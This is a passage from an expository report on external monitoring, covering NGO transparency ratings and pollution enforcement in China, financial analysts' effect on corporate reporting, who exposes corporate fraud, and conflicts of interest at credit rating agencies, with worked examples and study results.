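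Anderson, Buntaine and colleagues (2019), in *Non-Governmental Monitoring of Local Governments Increases Compliance with Central Mandates*, worked with IPE to test whether the ratings change anything. They scored 50 cities that nobody had rated before, paired those with similar scores, and randomly chose one city in each pair to have its rating published. The other 25 cities did not know they were being scored.

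Anderson and colleagues explain why publication might help with a simple model of a central government and a city. Let c be what it costs the central government to check the city, δ the cost to the central government of the public discontent that a failure to comply would cause, and e the fraction of that cost it can recover by stepping in. If the probability that the city is breaking the rules is p, checking is worth the expense when p × e × δ is greater than c. The city can get away with breaking the rules up to the point where the two are equal, so in equilibrium

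p = c / (eδ).

Suppose checking costs c = 2, discontent costs δ = 10 and enforcement recovers half of δ. Then p is 2 / (0.5 × 10), or 40 percent. A campaign group that does half the checking for free lowers c to 1 and p to 20 percent. Heavier punishments don't change p in this model, because the central government responds to them by checking less often. A group could also reduce p by stirring up discontent, which raises δ, but the Chinese authorities would probably not let it continue.

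After a year, the average score of the rated cities had risen from 39.9 to 48.8, and that of the unrated cities from 39.8 to 41.5. The gap was still about seven points after two years, though by then the result was less certain (p = 0.06). The true effect may be larger, since unrated cities also improved when another city in their province was rated. But Anderson and colleagues had picked cities they expected to respond well.

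The public hardly seems to have noticed the ratings. Posts and news stories about pollution did not increase overall in the rated cities, and there was only weak evidence of more petitions to environmental bureaus. Only five of the ten officials interviewed in rated cities had heard of the index, but all 20 interviewed across both groups said that higher levels of government were telling them to disclose more. The most likely explanation is that the ratings helped those higher levels spot cities that were not disclosing enough. Scoring each city took the research team about a week of one person's time, so a ministry checking hundreds of cities would save a lot of work by using IPE's scores.

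### Cleaner air after the ratings

*Transparency by Chinese cities reduces pollution violations and improves air quality* (Liu, Buntaine and colleagues, 2025) followed the same 50 cities until 2020. The rated cities had 37 percent fewer days on which a monitored plant broke a limit than the unrated cities, or about six fewer a month in each city. They also had about 90 percent more inspections. Concentrations of PM2.5, the fine particles most harmful to health, fell by 9.6 percent relative to the unrated cities. The researchers calculate that the cleaner air prevented 2,008 deaths a year in the 25 rated cities.

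As in the complaints experiment, violations fell among the quarter of plants that had committed the most beforehand and hardly changed among the rest. The researchers found no sign that cities had closed dirty plants or that plants had tampered with their sensors, and satellite measurements confirmed the fall in particles. Online searches about pollution did not rise, and violations also fell at companies that do not sell to consumers. VoxDev's *Increasing government transparency reduced pollution violations and improved air quality in China* (2025), a summary of the study for general readers, concludes that stricter regulation fits the evidence better as an explanation than direct public pressure on firms.

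The size of these effects is somewhat uncertain. Liu and colleagues describe the 37 percent estimate as noisy. Their inspection records start only in 2017, more than a year after the first ratings, so they could not check whether the rated cities had already been inspecting more. They registered the core design in advance, but not most of the measures they later used.

The air quality result is also surprisingly large for a seven-point rise in a disclosure score. Industry, excluding power stations, produced 32 percent of China's PM2.5 in 2010, so if nothing else had changed, industrial emissions would have had to fall by about 30 percent to cut the total by 9.6 percent. Cities may well have tightened controls on other sources too, as the researchers expected, but the researchers did not measure this separately.

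The trial shows that publishing ratings led to cleaner air, but it does not make clear whether the extra disclosure caused the improvement. By the second year, the unrated cities were publishing more about companies' violations than the rated ones, scoring 14.3 out of 23 on that item against 13.4. Other disclosures may have mattered more, or officials who had seen their city in a public ranking may have thought they were being watched and enforced the rules more strictly in general.

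### Pressure on listed companies

Other trials have targeted companies listed on China's stock exchanges. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Informal regulation by nongovernmental organizations enhances corporate compliance*, told randomly chosen companies in highly polluting industries that a campaign group was monitoring their environmental disclosures. The companies then disclosed more, especially those that were privately owned or had disclosed little before. Threatening to report companies to regulators and threatening to report them to the market both increased disclosure. However, companies with strong political connections did not respond to the threat of regulators, presumably because they did not expect the regulator to act. Because the trial measured disclosure, it cannot show whether any of these companies polluted less.

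In *Do firms respond to calls for environmental improvements made by retail investors?*, Wong, Yu and colleagues (2024) measured pollution. They used the question-and-answer websites on which Chinese listed companies must respond to small investors. When a plant belonging to a company in one of the treatment groups broke a pollution limit, the researchers posted a request to fix the problem. Some posts added that the investor would publicise the matter on Weibo, which the researchers then did. Others asked the company to describe its plans in its next filing.

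According to their preliminary draft, 36.4 percent of companies replied with specific details of the violation and how they would prevent another. The plants' daily violation rate fell from 16.2 percent in the four weeks before the post to 12.0 percent in the twelve weeks after it, while the control group's barely changed. Relative to the control group, the rate fell by 3.0 percentage points with the Weibo post, 2.6 with the simple request and 1.9 with the request for disclosure. Other plants owned by the same company also improved, so companies were not just shifting pollution from one plant to another.

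Asking for more disclosure had the weakest effect on violations and the strongest effect on what companies wrote in their annual filings. He and Xiahou (2025), in *The Demand, Supply, and Market Responses of Corporate ESG Actions*, likewise found that Chinese companies published more reports after receiving public questions about their environmental, social and governance ratings, although their performance on those issues also improved.

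Wong and colleagues take their results as evidence that small investors can put pressure on companies without going through a regulator. That may be right, but the experiment does not rule out a role for regulators. The stock exchanges require companies to answer, and environmental officials can read the posts as easily as investors can. State-owned companies cut their violations only when the request was also posted on Weibo, where public complaints had been so effective with regulators.

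### Other regulators and a freer press

The Chinese trials are better evidence of cause and effect than any available study of American newspapers, because the researchers chose at random who would face scrutiny. Whether the results would hold in another country depends largely on why its regulators fail to enforce the rules.

The bureaus in the complaints experiment had the data, the legal powers and apparently some spare capacity. They held back because strict enforcement was bad for growth, but public complaints gave them a reason to act. In a country where the regulator has too few inspectors, the same posts might only change which plants it visits. Where the law sets no clear limit, or the regulator has no power to punish, a complaint gives an official much less to act on. Complaints about AI developers to California's attorney general face the same difficulty. Where a regulator already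 enforces strictly, complaints would have little left to improve.

Officials' motives also differ between countries. A Chinese bureau chief fears unrest and a missed promotion. An American or European regulator may worry more about a court, a legislative committee or the next election, or may have a secure job and little reason to worry about criticism on social media. Bui suspected that the American toxic release data also affected firms through regulators, but she had no experiment to test this. The closest parallel that Anderson and colleagues cite is from Vietnam, another one-party state, where publishing an index of local governments' performance improved the administrative reforms that the central government had ordered.

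A free press could make complaints more or less effective. Reporters can investigate a violation and keep returning to it, and campaigners can criticise the government's policy as well as the plants that break its rules. But where people constantly complain in public, a post with ten likes is easy to ignore. Such posts may be effective in China partly because the authorities take any sign of collective anger seriously.

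Chinese campaign groups also work within limits that the government sets. One group that used IPE's method told Anderson and colleagues that a local government had sued it to stop the ratings, even though the provincial environmental bureau was encouraging it to continue. Another had to suspend its work during the annual political meetings in Beijing. The authorities considered rural drinking water too sensitive a subject and cancelled a third group's plan to have thousands of volunteers test it.

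## Financial analysts, reporters and company accounts

Pollution data depends on newspapers and campaign groups with small budgets, whereas company accounts have full-time professional readers. Few investors open an annual report themselves, but a large American company may have twenty or more financial analysts following it. Most of these analysts work for brokerage firms, which recover the cost of employing them through the commissions investors pay when they trade. Many of these firms also sell services to the companies their analysts cover.

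### What an analyst does with a filing

When a company files its accounts, analysts enter the figures in a model, usually a spreadsheet that links sales, costs and borrowing, and use it to forecast profits. They publish their forecasts with a recommendation to buy, hold or sell the shares. They can also question managers on the conference calls companies hold when announcing their results.

If a company's sales rise by 10 percent while the money its customers owe rises by 40 percent, it may be booking sales long before customers pay. An analyst who notices can ask about it on the earnings call, with investors listening, and cut her forecast if the answer is poor. If investors then sell, the managers' shares lose value and their jobs become less secure. Chen, Harford and Lin (2014), in *Do Analysts Matter for Governance?*, cite a survey of 401 chief financial officers in which more than 36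 percent ranked analysts as the most important influence on their company's share price.

### What happens when a company loses an analyst

Comparing companies followed by many analysts with companies followed by few does not show whether analysts improve companies' behaviour. Analysts may prefer to follow well-run companies, or fast-growing ones whose accounts are unusual for other reasons. Economists have therefore looked for natural experiments.

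When brokerage firms merge, a company can lose an analyst for reasons unrelated to its accounts. At the end of 1994 Paine Webber bought Kidder Peabody, and 257 companies had an analyst at both. The two firms had employed 109 analysts between them, and the merged firm kept 53. It retained more than four fifths of Paine Webber's analysts but fewer than a fifth of Kidder's, so a company that lost its Kidder analyst probably did so because of where the analyst worked.

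Irani and Oesch (2013), in *Monitoring and Corporate Disclosure*, studied 13 such mergers between 1994 and 2005, which affected 1,179 companies. They measured the change in these companies' reporting from the year before the merger to the year after it, then subtracted the change at unaffected companies. This removes anything that affected all companies alike, such as a new accounting rule. The difference is the effect of losing the analyst if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way.

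Their main measure of reporting quality starts from accruals, the part of reported profit that has not arrived as cash. If a company reports a profit of $100m and its operations brought in $60m, its accruals are $40m. Managers have some discretion over this part, because they must estimate such things as how many customers will pay. Irani and Oesch predicted each company's normal accruals from the pattern in its industry, its sales growth and its property and equipment, and then took the difference:

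abnormal accruals = |actual accruals − normal accruals|.

If the normal figure is $25m, the abnormal part is $15m. A large gap makes it harder to tell how the business is doing, but it does not prove manipulation, since the company may have had an unusual year.

The affected companies lost about one analyst each, relative to the others, and their abnormal accruals rose by about 12 percent of a standard deviation, a modest effect but one caused by losing a single analyst. The increase came from companies that had started with fewer analysts, about 12 on average, while companies with about 30 showed no significant change. Reporting also did not get worse at companies whose shareholders had strong rights, which suggests that analysts matter most where nobody else is monitoring managers. A plain comparison that ignored the mergers showed slightly worse reporting at companies with more analysts,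 and might have led Irani and Oesch to conclude that analysts were useless or harmful.

### Cash, pay and takeovers

Chen and colleagues asked whether managers also treat shareholders worse when fewer analysts are watching. They added brokerage closures to the mergers, which gave them 46 events between 2000 and 2010 that affected 1,340 companies. For the mergers, they kept only companies that the combined brokerage continued to cover, because a brokerage may drop a company for reasons related to the company itself.

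After a company lost an analyst, each extra dollar of cash it held added 33 cents less to shareholders' wealth, a drop of about one sixth. At companies that had started with around five analysts, the drop was 59 cents, or about a quarter. Investors apparently expected managers to waste more of the money. Chief executives' total pay rose by about 10.8 percent relative to pay at similar companies. The companies also made worse acquisitions. Over the five days around a takeover announcement, the buyer's share price did 1.3 percentage points worse than it would have otherwise.

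Weaker monitoring may not explain all of these results. When a company loses an analyst, investors also know less about it and may demand a higher return to invest in it. *The Real Effects of Financial Shocks* gives this as the reason that companies' investment fell by 1.9 percent of their assets and their new financing fell by 2.0 percent. But a company that finds it harder to raise money should have more use for the cash it already holds, so investors should value that cash more. They valued it less, which fits the idea that they trusted the managers less.

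The rise in pay is weaker evidence. Much of it seems to have come from large grants of new share options, which tie a chief executive's future wealth to the share price. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that boards may have been making up for the lost scrutiny rather than letting their chief executives take excessive pay.

Competition between companies seems to replace some of what analysts do. Chen and colleagues found the changes in cash values and pay mainly in industries with little competition. But according to *Does corporate governance matter in competitive industries?*, reporting quality fell more in competitive industries after analysts left. A manager with strong rivals can't afford to waste money, but may have more reason to make the company's results look better than they are.

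### Who exposed the large frauds

A manager who knows that analysts are watching may never start to cheat, and the removal studies pick up some of that deterrence. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied who exposes managers who do cheat. They examined 216 alleged frauds between 1996 and 2004 at American companies with more than $750m in assets. They started from shareholder lawsuits, since law firms sue after almost any sharp fall in a share price, and discarded cases that courts dismissed or that settled for less than $3m. They then read about 800 news articles per case to find out who had set off the scandal. For Enron, they named the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the executive whom the press called the whistleblower.

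In 64 cases the company's own management or board revealed the problem. The table breaks down the other 152. The second column gives more weight to frauds that led to larger fines and settlements.

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases | Share weighted by fines and settlements |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 17.1% | 16.8% |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 14.5% | 13.9% |
| Analysts | 13.8% | 15.9% |
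| Media | 13.2% | 23.5% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Auditors | 10.5% | 7.4% |
| SEC | 6.6% | 5.7% |
| Clients or competitors | 4.6% | 1.8% |
| Shareholders | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Law firms | 3.3% | 2.3% |

Other figures circulate because the 2007 version by Dyck and colleagues attributed 19 percent of cases to employees, 14 percent to auditors and 6 percent to the SEC. The short sellers' share is the least certain in the table. They openly exposed only five cases, and the researchers assigned them 17 more because bets against the company had been unusually large in the months before the news broke.

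Auditors and the SEC, whose legal duties most obviously include catching false accounts, together exposed about one case in six. No other group came close to exposing a majority, and if any one group had stopped looking, others could still have exposed more than four fifths of the cases. That figure is slightly too high because the groups depend on one another. A reporter may have had a tip from an employee who never came forward, and the researchers could not always tell. The study covers only frauds that came to light, so it cannot measure how many went undiscovered or how many an auditor stopped before the public heard of them.

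Reporters account for almost a quarter of exposures by value but only 13 percent by number. A scoop about a famous company makes a journalist's name, so reporters may not find an obscure one worth months of work. Of the 17 journalists whose careers Dyck et al. followed, 18 percent won a promotion within a year, against 10 percent of colleagues in similar jobs, and none was demoted, against 12 percent. Nearly all the exposures in daily papers appeared in the *Wall Street Journal* or the *New York Times*. Those papers may have better sources, or enough advertisers to risk offending one. When *Fortune* was preparing a critical article about Enron, three of the company's executives flew to New York to talk its editors out of it.

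Auditors have worse incentives. Half of those who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with about 15 percent of auditors at companies where someone else exposed it, and they did not win significantly more business elsewhere. The first group includes only 16 auditors, but the difference is very large. Analysts who exposed a fraud were no more likely to be promoted. Half of them were already in an annual ranking of the best analysts in their industry, compared with a tenth of other analysts following the same companies, so perhaps only analysts with an established reputation can take the risk.

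Employees know the most about fraud at their firms but also risk the most by revealing it. In 82 percent of the cases where an employee's name became public, the employee reported being fired, forced to resign or given majorly changed duties. American law gives people who reveal fraud against the government 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care, where the government pays many of the bills, and 14 percent elsewhere. Frivolous lawsuits, the usual objection to paying informants, did not make up a higher share of suits in health care.

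Rules can also change who exposes fraud. In October 2002, after the collapse of Enron and WorldCom, a new auditing standard gave auditors more responsibility for detecting fraud. Auditors' share of fraud exposures rose from 6 percent in the earlier part of the period to 24 percent in the later part. The scandals had also frightened auditors, so the standard may not explain the whole increase.

### The price of quarterly targets

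Managers soon come to treat an analyst's forecast as a target. Suppose a company with 100 million shares is on course to earn 98 cents a share this quarter, and analysts expect $1.00. Ignoring tax, managers can close the gap by cutting $2m from research before the quarter ends. The cut raises reported earnings immediately, while any patents the research might have produced would have been years away.

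He and Tian (2013), in *The dark side of analyst coverage*, found that companies covered by more analysts produced fewer patents, and that later patents cited theirs less often. In their 2012 draft, an increase in coverage from the lower to the upper quartile was associated with 10.2 percent fewer patents the following year and 22.8 percent fewer citations. Brokerage mergers and closures also help to separate cause from correlation here. Companies that lost an analyst this way later did better on both measures than similar companies that did not. The link between coverage and fewer patents was strongest when a company was about to narrowly miss its earnings target, which is when the pressure to cut costs should be greatest.

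Analysts may discourage one kind of earnings manipulation and encourage another. In *Analyst Coverage and Real Earnings Management* (2014), Irani and Oesch report that companies that lost an analyst manipulated accruals more but did less "real" earnings management, which means changing the business itself, for example by postponing spending, to meet an earnings target. An analyst who can spot a manipulated accounting estimate will find it harder to object to a smaller research budget. Chen and colleagues, however, found more of both kinds after analysts left. Analyst coverage may also hurt employees, as well as patenting. In *Do Financial Analysts Influence Employee Treatment?*, Abdulsalam found that companies treated their employees better after a brokerage merger removed an analyst.

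He and Tian themselves warn against concluding that analysts harm shareholders or society. Some companies may spend too much on research, and an analyst who stops them helps investors. Guo, Perez-Castrillo and Toldrà-Simats (2019), in *Firms’ innovation strategy under the shadow of analyst coverage*, add that companies under more scrutiny cut their own research but also buy more innovative firms and invest in start-ups. Counting only the company's own patents will miss part of that activity.

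The effect may also depend on what analysts write about. Wang, Liu and Luo (2025), in *Analyst Coverage and Corporate Innovation*, applied the same method in China and found the opposite, that companies that lost analysts innovated less. The loss of analysts who had written about innovation accounted for the decline. If investors hear about a promising project as well as the quarter's profit, managers have less reason to sacrifice the project.

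### Analysts whose employers want the company's business

Investment banks earn fees when a company issues shares or buys a rival. An analyst at such a bank who tells investors to sell that company's shares may lose her employer the next deal. In 1999 the economists Michaely and Womack, cited by Dyck and colleagues, found that newly listed shares did worse when the "buy" recommendation came from analysts at the bank that had handled the listing than when it came from analysts elsewhere. Bond rating agencies have an even more direct conflict, since the borrower pays for the rating.

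Analysts also need access to companies. A company could once tell a friendly analyst something important before the public knew it, so an analyst who asked awkward questions risked losing her best source. The SEC banned this selective disclosure in 2000 with Regulation Fair Disclosure. In 2002 the brokerage industry's regulator restricted bankers' influence over analysts and analysts' pay, and a 2003 settlement required the largest investment banks to separate research from banking.

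These reforms addressed the analyst's pay and reporting line, but her employer still wants business from the companies she covers. A conflicted analyst can still be useful, because she may ask why customers are not paying even if her recommendations are too generous. Irani and Oesch studied mergers starting in 1994, well before the reforms, and Chen and colleagues studied mergers up to 2010, well after them. In both studies, accounts got worse when analysts left, but neither study was designed to test whether the reforms made analysts more effective.

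### Software that reads filings

Programs now fetch far more annual reports than people do, and some of them also assess the wording. Irani and Oesch used one such method to check their results. The Fog index estimates how many years of schooling a reader needs to understand a text:

Fog = 0.4 × (average words per sentence + percentage of words with three or more syllables).

On the Fog index, a report that averages 20 words per sentence and has 25 percent long words scores 0.4 × (20 + 25), or 18 years of schooling. A program can score thousands of reports this way, more than any analyst could read. The finding that reporting deteriorates when an analyst leaves also held when text measures like this one replaced accruals. But a company can improve its score by shortening its sentences without making its finances easier to understand.

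Companies seem to adjust their writing for software that reads their filings. In 2011 Loughran and McDonald published a list of words that carry a negative meaning in finance, which investors' programs could use to measure a report's tone. Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found in *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* that companies whose filings attracted more machine downloads later used fewer of the listed words. These companies also made their filings easier for software to process. Newer language models assess a passage in context, so swapping single words should work less often. However, a company can run the same kind of model on its own drafts and keep rewriting until the result is favourable.

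## Credit rating agencies and who pays them

A credit rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay its debts and gives it a letter grade. On Standard & Poor's (S&P) scale, AAA is the best grade and BBB− is the lowest that counts as "investment grade". Bonds rated below BBB− are called speculative, or "junk". S&P, Moody's and Fitch dominate the business, and the borrower usually pays for the rating.

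### How accounts become a grade

An agency starts from the borrower's accounts and often adjusts them. Suppose a retailer reports debts of $500m and annual earnings of $120m before interest and tax, a ratio of about 4.2. It also has long leases on its shops, and the agency values the rent due at $100m. If the agency counts that as debt, the ratio rises to 5. The agency's analysts also make "soft" adjustments for factors such as management quality.

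Managers show rating agency analysts plans and forecasts that the public never sees. The SEC's ban on selective disclosure exempted rating agencies until 2010, and they now receive such information under confidentiality agreements. A committee votes on the rating, which the agency can change as the borrower's finances change.

Credit ratings save investors a lot of reading. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, point out that ratings let people with little information compare tens of thousands of securities on a single scale.

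Ratings moved bond prices even when they had no legal force and contained little new information. In 1909 John Moody published a book that graded most listed American railroad bonds, largely from public data. Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt (2024), in *The Value of Ratings*, found that when Moody graded a bond lower than its market price implied, its yield rose by 0.14 to 0.26 percentage points. A bond's yield is the return to someone who buys it at the current price, so a higher yield means a lower price.

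### Moody's finer grades of 1982

Agencies usually change a rating when something has happened to the company, which makes it hard to tell whether investors are responding to the rating or to the event. On 26 April 1982 Moody's provided a natural experiment by splitting its broad grades into three. A company rated A, for example, now got an A1, A2 or A3. Moody's gave no warning and regraded all the bonds at once, and the companies were no riskier or safer than the day before.

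Kliger and Sarig (2000), in *The Information Value of Bond Ratings*, found that a better rating than investors expected raised the value of a company's debt and lowered the value of its shares. A worse rating than expected had the opposite effect. The value of the company as a whole stayed the same in both cases.

A possible reason shareholders lose from a good rating is that lower risk shifts value from them to lenders. Suppose a company owes $100m and its assets will be worth either $90m or $130m when the debt falls due, with equal probability. Lenders will get $90m or $100m, an average of $95m, and shareholders will get nothing or $30m, an average of $15m. If investors then learn that the company is safer than they thought, and its assets will be worth either $105m or $115m, lenders can expect the full $100m and shareholders only $10m. The expected total is still $110m, but $5m has moved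 from shareholders to lenders. Option prices fit this explanation, since they showed that investors expected smaller swings in the share price after a good surprise.

Most of the evidence is consistent, but *The Independent Impact of Credit Rating Changes* (Liu, Seyyed and Smith, 1999) reports a significant change in yields only for bonds that Moody's had in effect downgraded.

A better grade helps a company when it next borrows. Tang (2009) found in *Information asymmetry and firms' credit market access* that investors had partly guessed which companies would do well in the regrading, but those companies' borrowing costs still fell more than those of companies that did badly. The better-graded companies then issued more debt, invested more, held less cash and grew faster. A rating can therefore affect what a company does even when its business is the same.

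### Laws and contracts that refer to ratings

Ratings also affect investors who don't care about an agency's opinion. Many pension funds and money market funds are allowed to hold only investment-grade securities, and insurers have to keep more capital against bonds with low ratings. When a bond is downgraded from BBB− to BB+, some of its holders must sell it, even if they think the company is sound.

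Companies try to avoid downgrades. Kisgen (2006), in *Credit Ratings and Capital Structure*, found that companies close to an upgrade or a downgrade issued less debt relative to equity than companies in the middle of a grade, by about 1 percent of their assets a year. In *Do Firms Target Credit Ratings or Leverage Levels?* (2009), he found that in the year after a downgrade, companies issued less net debt relative to equity than others, by 1.5 to 2.0 percent of assets. Those downgraded to junk were about twice as likely as other companies to reduce their debt. Upgrades had no such effect on later borrowing.

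Kemper and Rao (2013), in *Do Credit Ratings Really Affect Capital Structure?*, confirm that companies near a rating change borrow less, but doubt that ratings are among managers' main concerns. The direct effect of ratings is hard to isolate, because a company near a downgrade often has other reasons to borrow less. Changes in Moody's methods provide a cleaner test. When Moody's starts counting more of a company's existing obligations as debt, the company tends to borrow less and grow more slowly the following year, although it owes no more than before.

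A company that borrows less to protect its credit rating becomes safer for its lenders, so it is not gaming the rating. Replacing a loan with a long lease might be gaming, which is one reason the agencies adjust companies' accounts.

### When borrowers began to pay

Until the early 1970s, investors paid for ratings by subscribing to the agencies' publications. In 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds, and S&P followed in July 1974. A common explanation is that photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share a subscription. Under this issuer-pays arrangement, anyone can see a rating for free, but the agency's paying customer wants a high rating rather than the accurate one that investors want.

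Moody's began charging issuers four years before S&P did. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings than S&P. After S&P started charging them too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A general improvement in companies' finances cannot explain why S&P caught up, because it would have raised Moody's ratings as well.

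S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20 percent of a rating category. That cut the interest rate by roughly 10 basis points, saving the typical issuer $51,000 a year in 1974, or over $222,000 in 2010 dollars. The ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

A higher rating can be just as accurate as a lower one. Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, argues that a company tells an agency more when the two are under contract. He found that the more optimistic ratings of agencies paid by issuers predicted higher future profits, and that these agencies became better and quicker at predicting default than agencies paid by investors. Better information could also explain why S&P raised its ratings mostly for the clients that paid the most, if those clients talked to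 it the most. It is less clear why a company with more to gain from a good rating would have more favourable private information. The switch to issuer-pay may have produced both better information and some favouritism.

Rating agencies can benefit financially from giving higher ratings. In 2010, Moody's and Fitch moved American municipal bonds to a more favourable scale, although the cities and states issuing them were no more creditworthy. In *Do Rating Agencies Benefit from Providing Higher Ratings?*, Beatty, Gillette and colleagues (2019) found that the two agencies then earned larger fees and gained market share.

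### Shopping for the best of three grades

A borrower can ask several agencies what rating they would give and then hire the most generous. This "rating shopping" inflates published ratings even if every agency is honest.

Suppose three agencies are right on average, their errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, and the borrower publishes only the best of their three grades. Two such grades differ by 2/√π, or about 1.13 standard deviations, on average. Three grades form three pairs, and adding up the three gaps counts the distance between the best and the worst grade twice. That distance therefore averages

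3 × 1.13 / 2 ≈ 1.69 standard deviations.

The best of three agencies' grades is on average about 0.85 standard deviations above the truth, which by symmetry is half the average gap between the highest and lowest grades. If a bond deserves 60 points out of 100, the agencies' errors have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the issuer publishes only the best score, that score averages 63.4. With five agencies, it would average about 64.7.

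Independence of errors is a strong assumption, because agencies read the same accounts and use similar methods. If their errors have correlation ρ, the upward bias shrinks to 0.85 × √(1 − ρ), which is 0.42 standard deviations when ρ is 0.75. Credit ratings from different agencies are usually close, unlike ratings of companies' environmental and social records. But a second or third rating will not reveal an error that the agencies share.

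Investors could subtract the expected bias if they knew how many agencies the borrower had asked. They could also insist on seeing every rating and use the middle one, which in this example is right on average. Until July 2005, Lehman Brothers classified bonds in its widely used index by the lower of their S&P and Moody's ratings, according to Becker and Milbourn. It then added Fitch's ratings and began to use the middle of the three. The lower of two unbiased ratings is on average 0.56 standard deviations below the truth, so bonds with all three ratings would on average be classified higher even if no agency relaxed its standards. If S&P rated a bond just above junk and Moody's rated it just below, the issuer now had good reason to seek a rating from Fitch.

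### What happened when Fitch grew

Politicians and investors have often called for more competition between rating agencies, hoping it would improve ratings. Becker and Milbourn tested whether it does by studying Fitch, which grew rapidly after a merger in 1997. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than a tenth of bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Its share grew faster in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn could check whether ratings by S&P and Moody's changed more where Fitch had gained more market share.

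Where Fitch had a larger market share, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and those ratings matched bond yields less closely and predicted default less well. In one estimate, companies that S&P rated as junk were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as investment-grade companies when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

Accounting ratios predicted default no less well in the industries Fitch moved into, which suggests that Fitch had not simply chosen industries where default was already hard to predict. Ratings also did not rise because borrowers shopped among the three agencies, since S&P and Moody's rated virtually every corporate bond that Fitch did. Becker and Milbourn think reputation may explain the results. An agency that expects large profits for years has a strong reason to protect its reputation, and a new rival reduces those profits.

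Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, dispute the first of these findings. When they controlled for unobserved differences between industries, they found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. This casts serious doubt on the claim that competition inflated corporate ratings, though it does not by itself explain why ratings became worse at predicting default. Corporate ratings generally became stricter. A company whose finances earned a AAA in 1985 would have received only AA− by 2009.

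*Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* covers 2000 to 2016 and reports that S&P and Moody's gave governments higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ratings after DBRS, a smaller agency, gained share.

### Mortgage securities before 2008

The agencies' worst failure was in rating mortgage securities, a market where they had a few very large customers. To create a mortgage security, an investment bank pools thousands of home loans and sells claims on the repayments in slices. Suppose a pool contains $100m of loans and the lower slices absorb the first $20m of losses. The top $80m is safe unless losses exceed $20m, so an agency may rate it AAA even if many of the borrowers are poor risks. The safety of the top slice depends heavily on how likely those borrowers are to default at the same time. Banks also bundled lower slices from many pools into new securities,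 called collateralised debt obligations, and obtained AAA ratings for large parts of these too.

A company that occasionally issues a bond has little power over a rating agency, but a bank that arranges dozens of mortgage deals a year can take a lot of business elsewhere. When the SEC examined the agencies in 2008, it found that 12 arrangers accounted for 80 percent of a sample of 642 deals backed by subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit).

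The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, reported in 2011 that Moody's had given AAA ratings to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. By comparison, only six private-sector American companies had a AAA rating in early 2010. The commission also found that Moody's gave AAA ratings to 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006, and later downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA that year.

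Moody's employees testified that the firm cared more about revenue and market share after it became a listed company. Its chief executive, Raymond McDaniel, told his board in October 2007 that ratings quality had "surprisingly few friends" (quoted in Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens*). He explained that issuers wanted high ratings and that investors who already owned a security did not want it downgraded.

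The agencies replied that almost everyone, including banks and regulators with their own data, had failed to foresee a nationwide fall in house prices. They also argued in court that a rating is an opinion and is protected as free speech. When the US government sued S&P in 2013, S&P described its public claims of independence and objectivity as "puffery" that no investor should rely on. The judge rejected that argument. S&P settled with the federal government and several states for $1.375bn in 2015, and Moody's settled similar claims for about $864m in 2017.

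The small size of later losses is a better defence for the agencies than the puffery argument. A downgraded security does not necessarily default, and Ospina and Uhlig (2018), in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, calculated that AAA mortgage securities had lost only 2.3 percent on average by 2013. They call the misrating of these securities modest. But their figure excludes collateralised debt obligations, which were much more vulnerable to many borrowers defaulting together.

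Honest error is hard to separate from the conflict of interest. All three agencies underestimated how far house prices could fall, and comparing their ratings will not expose a mistake they shared. But an agency that had adopted stricter assumptions on its own would have lost deals to the other two, so none had much reason to look for the mistake. Jiang and colleagues also note that two studies comparing agencies' ratings of mortgage securities fit their own finding about the 1970s.

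### What the Dodd-Frank Act changed

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 told federal regulators to remove references to credit ratings from their rules, so that investors would have to form their own views. When the SEC asked market participants about a similar idea in 2008, 79 percent opposed it. The Act also created an office at the SEC to inspect the rating agencies every year and made it easier to sue them.

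One of the liability provisions failed almost at once. It exposed agencies to lawsuits as experts if an issuer quoted their ratings in its offering documents, so the agencies refused to let issuers quote them. SEC rules required the offering documents for securities backed by loans to disclose ratings, so new deals stalled. Within days the SEC stopped enforcing the disclosure requirement.

Congress let issuers keep paying the agencies that rate their securities. The Senate had voted for a board that would choose which agency rated each new security of this kind, but in the final Act Congress only asked the SEC to study the idea, and the SEC never adopted it.

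The threat of punishment seems to have made the agencies more cautious without making them more accurate. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, found that after the Act corporate ratings fell, agencies gave more false warnings of default, and investors learnt less from downgrades. An agency that expects to be punished only for ratings that are too high can protect itself by lowering all of them. The study of government ratings is somewhat more encouraging. It suggests that pressure from regulators weakened agencies' tendency to inflate ratings to win business.

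### Private ratings in 2025 and 2026

Ratings remain important in private credit, where investment funds lend directly to companies and the loans do not trade on a public market. American life insurers buy many of these loans. States regulate insurers, so Dodd-Frank's instruction to federal regulators did not apply to them, and the capital an insurer must hold still depends largely on ratings. Many of these ratings come in private letters that only the borrower and its investors see.

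An insurer investing in this market may want a generous rating as much as the borrower does, because it lets the insurer hold less capital against the loan. In November 2025 Colm Kelleher, the chairman of the Swiss bank UBS, warned that insurers were exploiting differences between agencies, and compared this to what happened with subprime mortgages. He was particularly worried about the rapid growth of small agencies.

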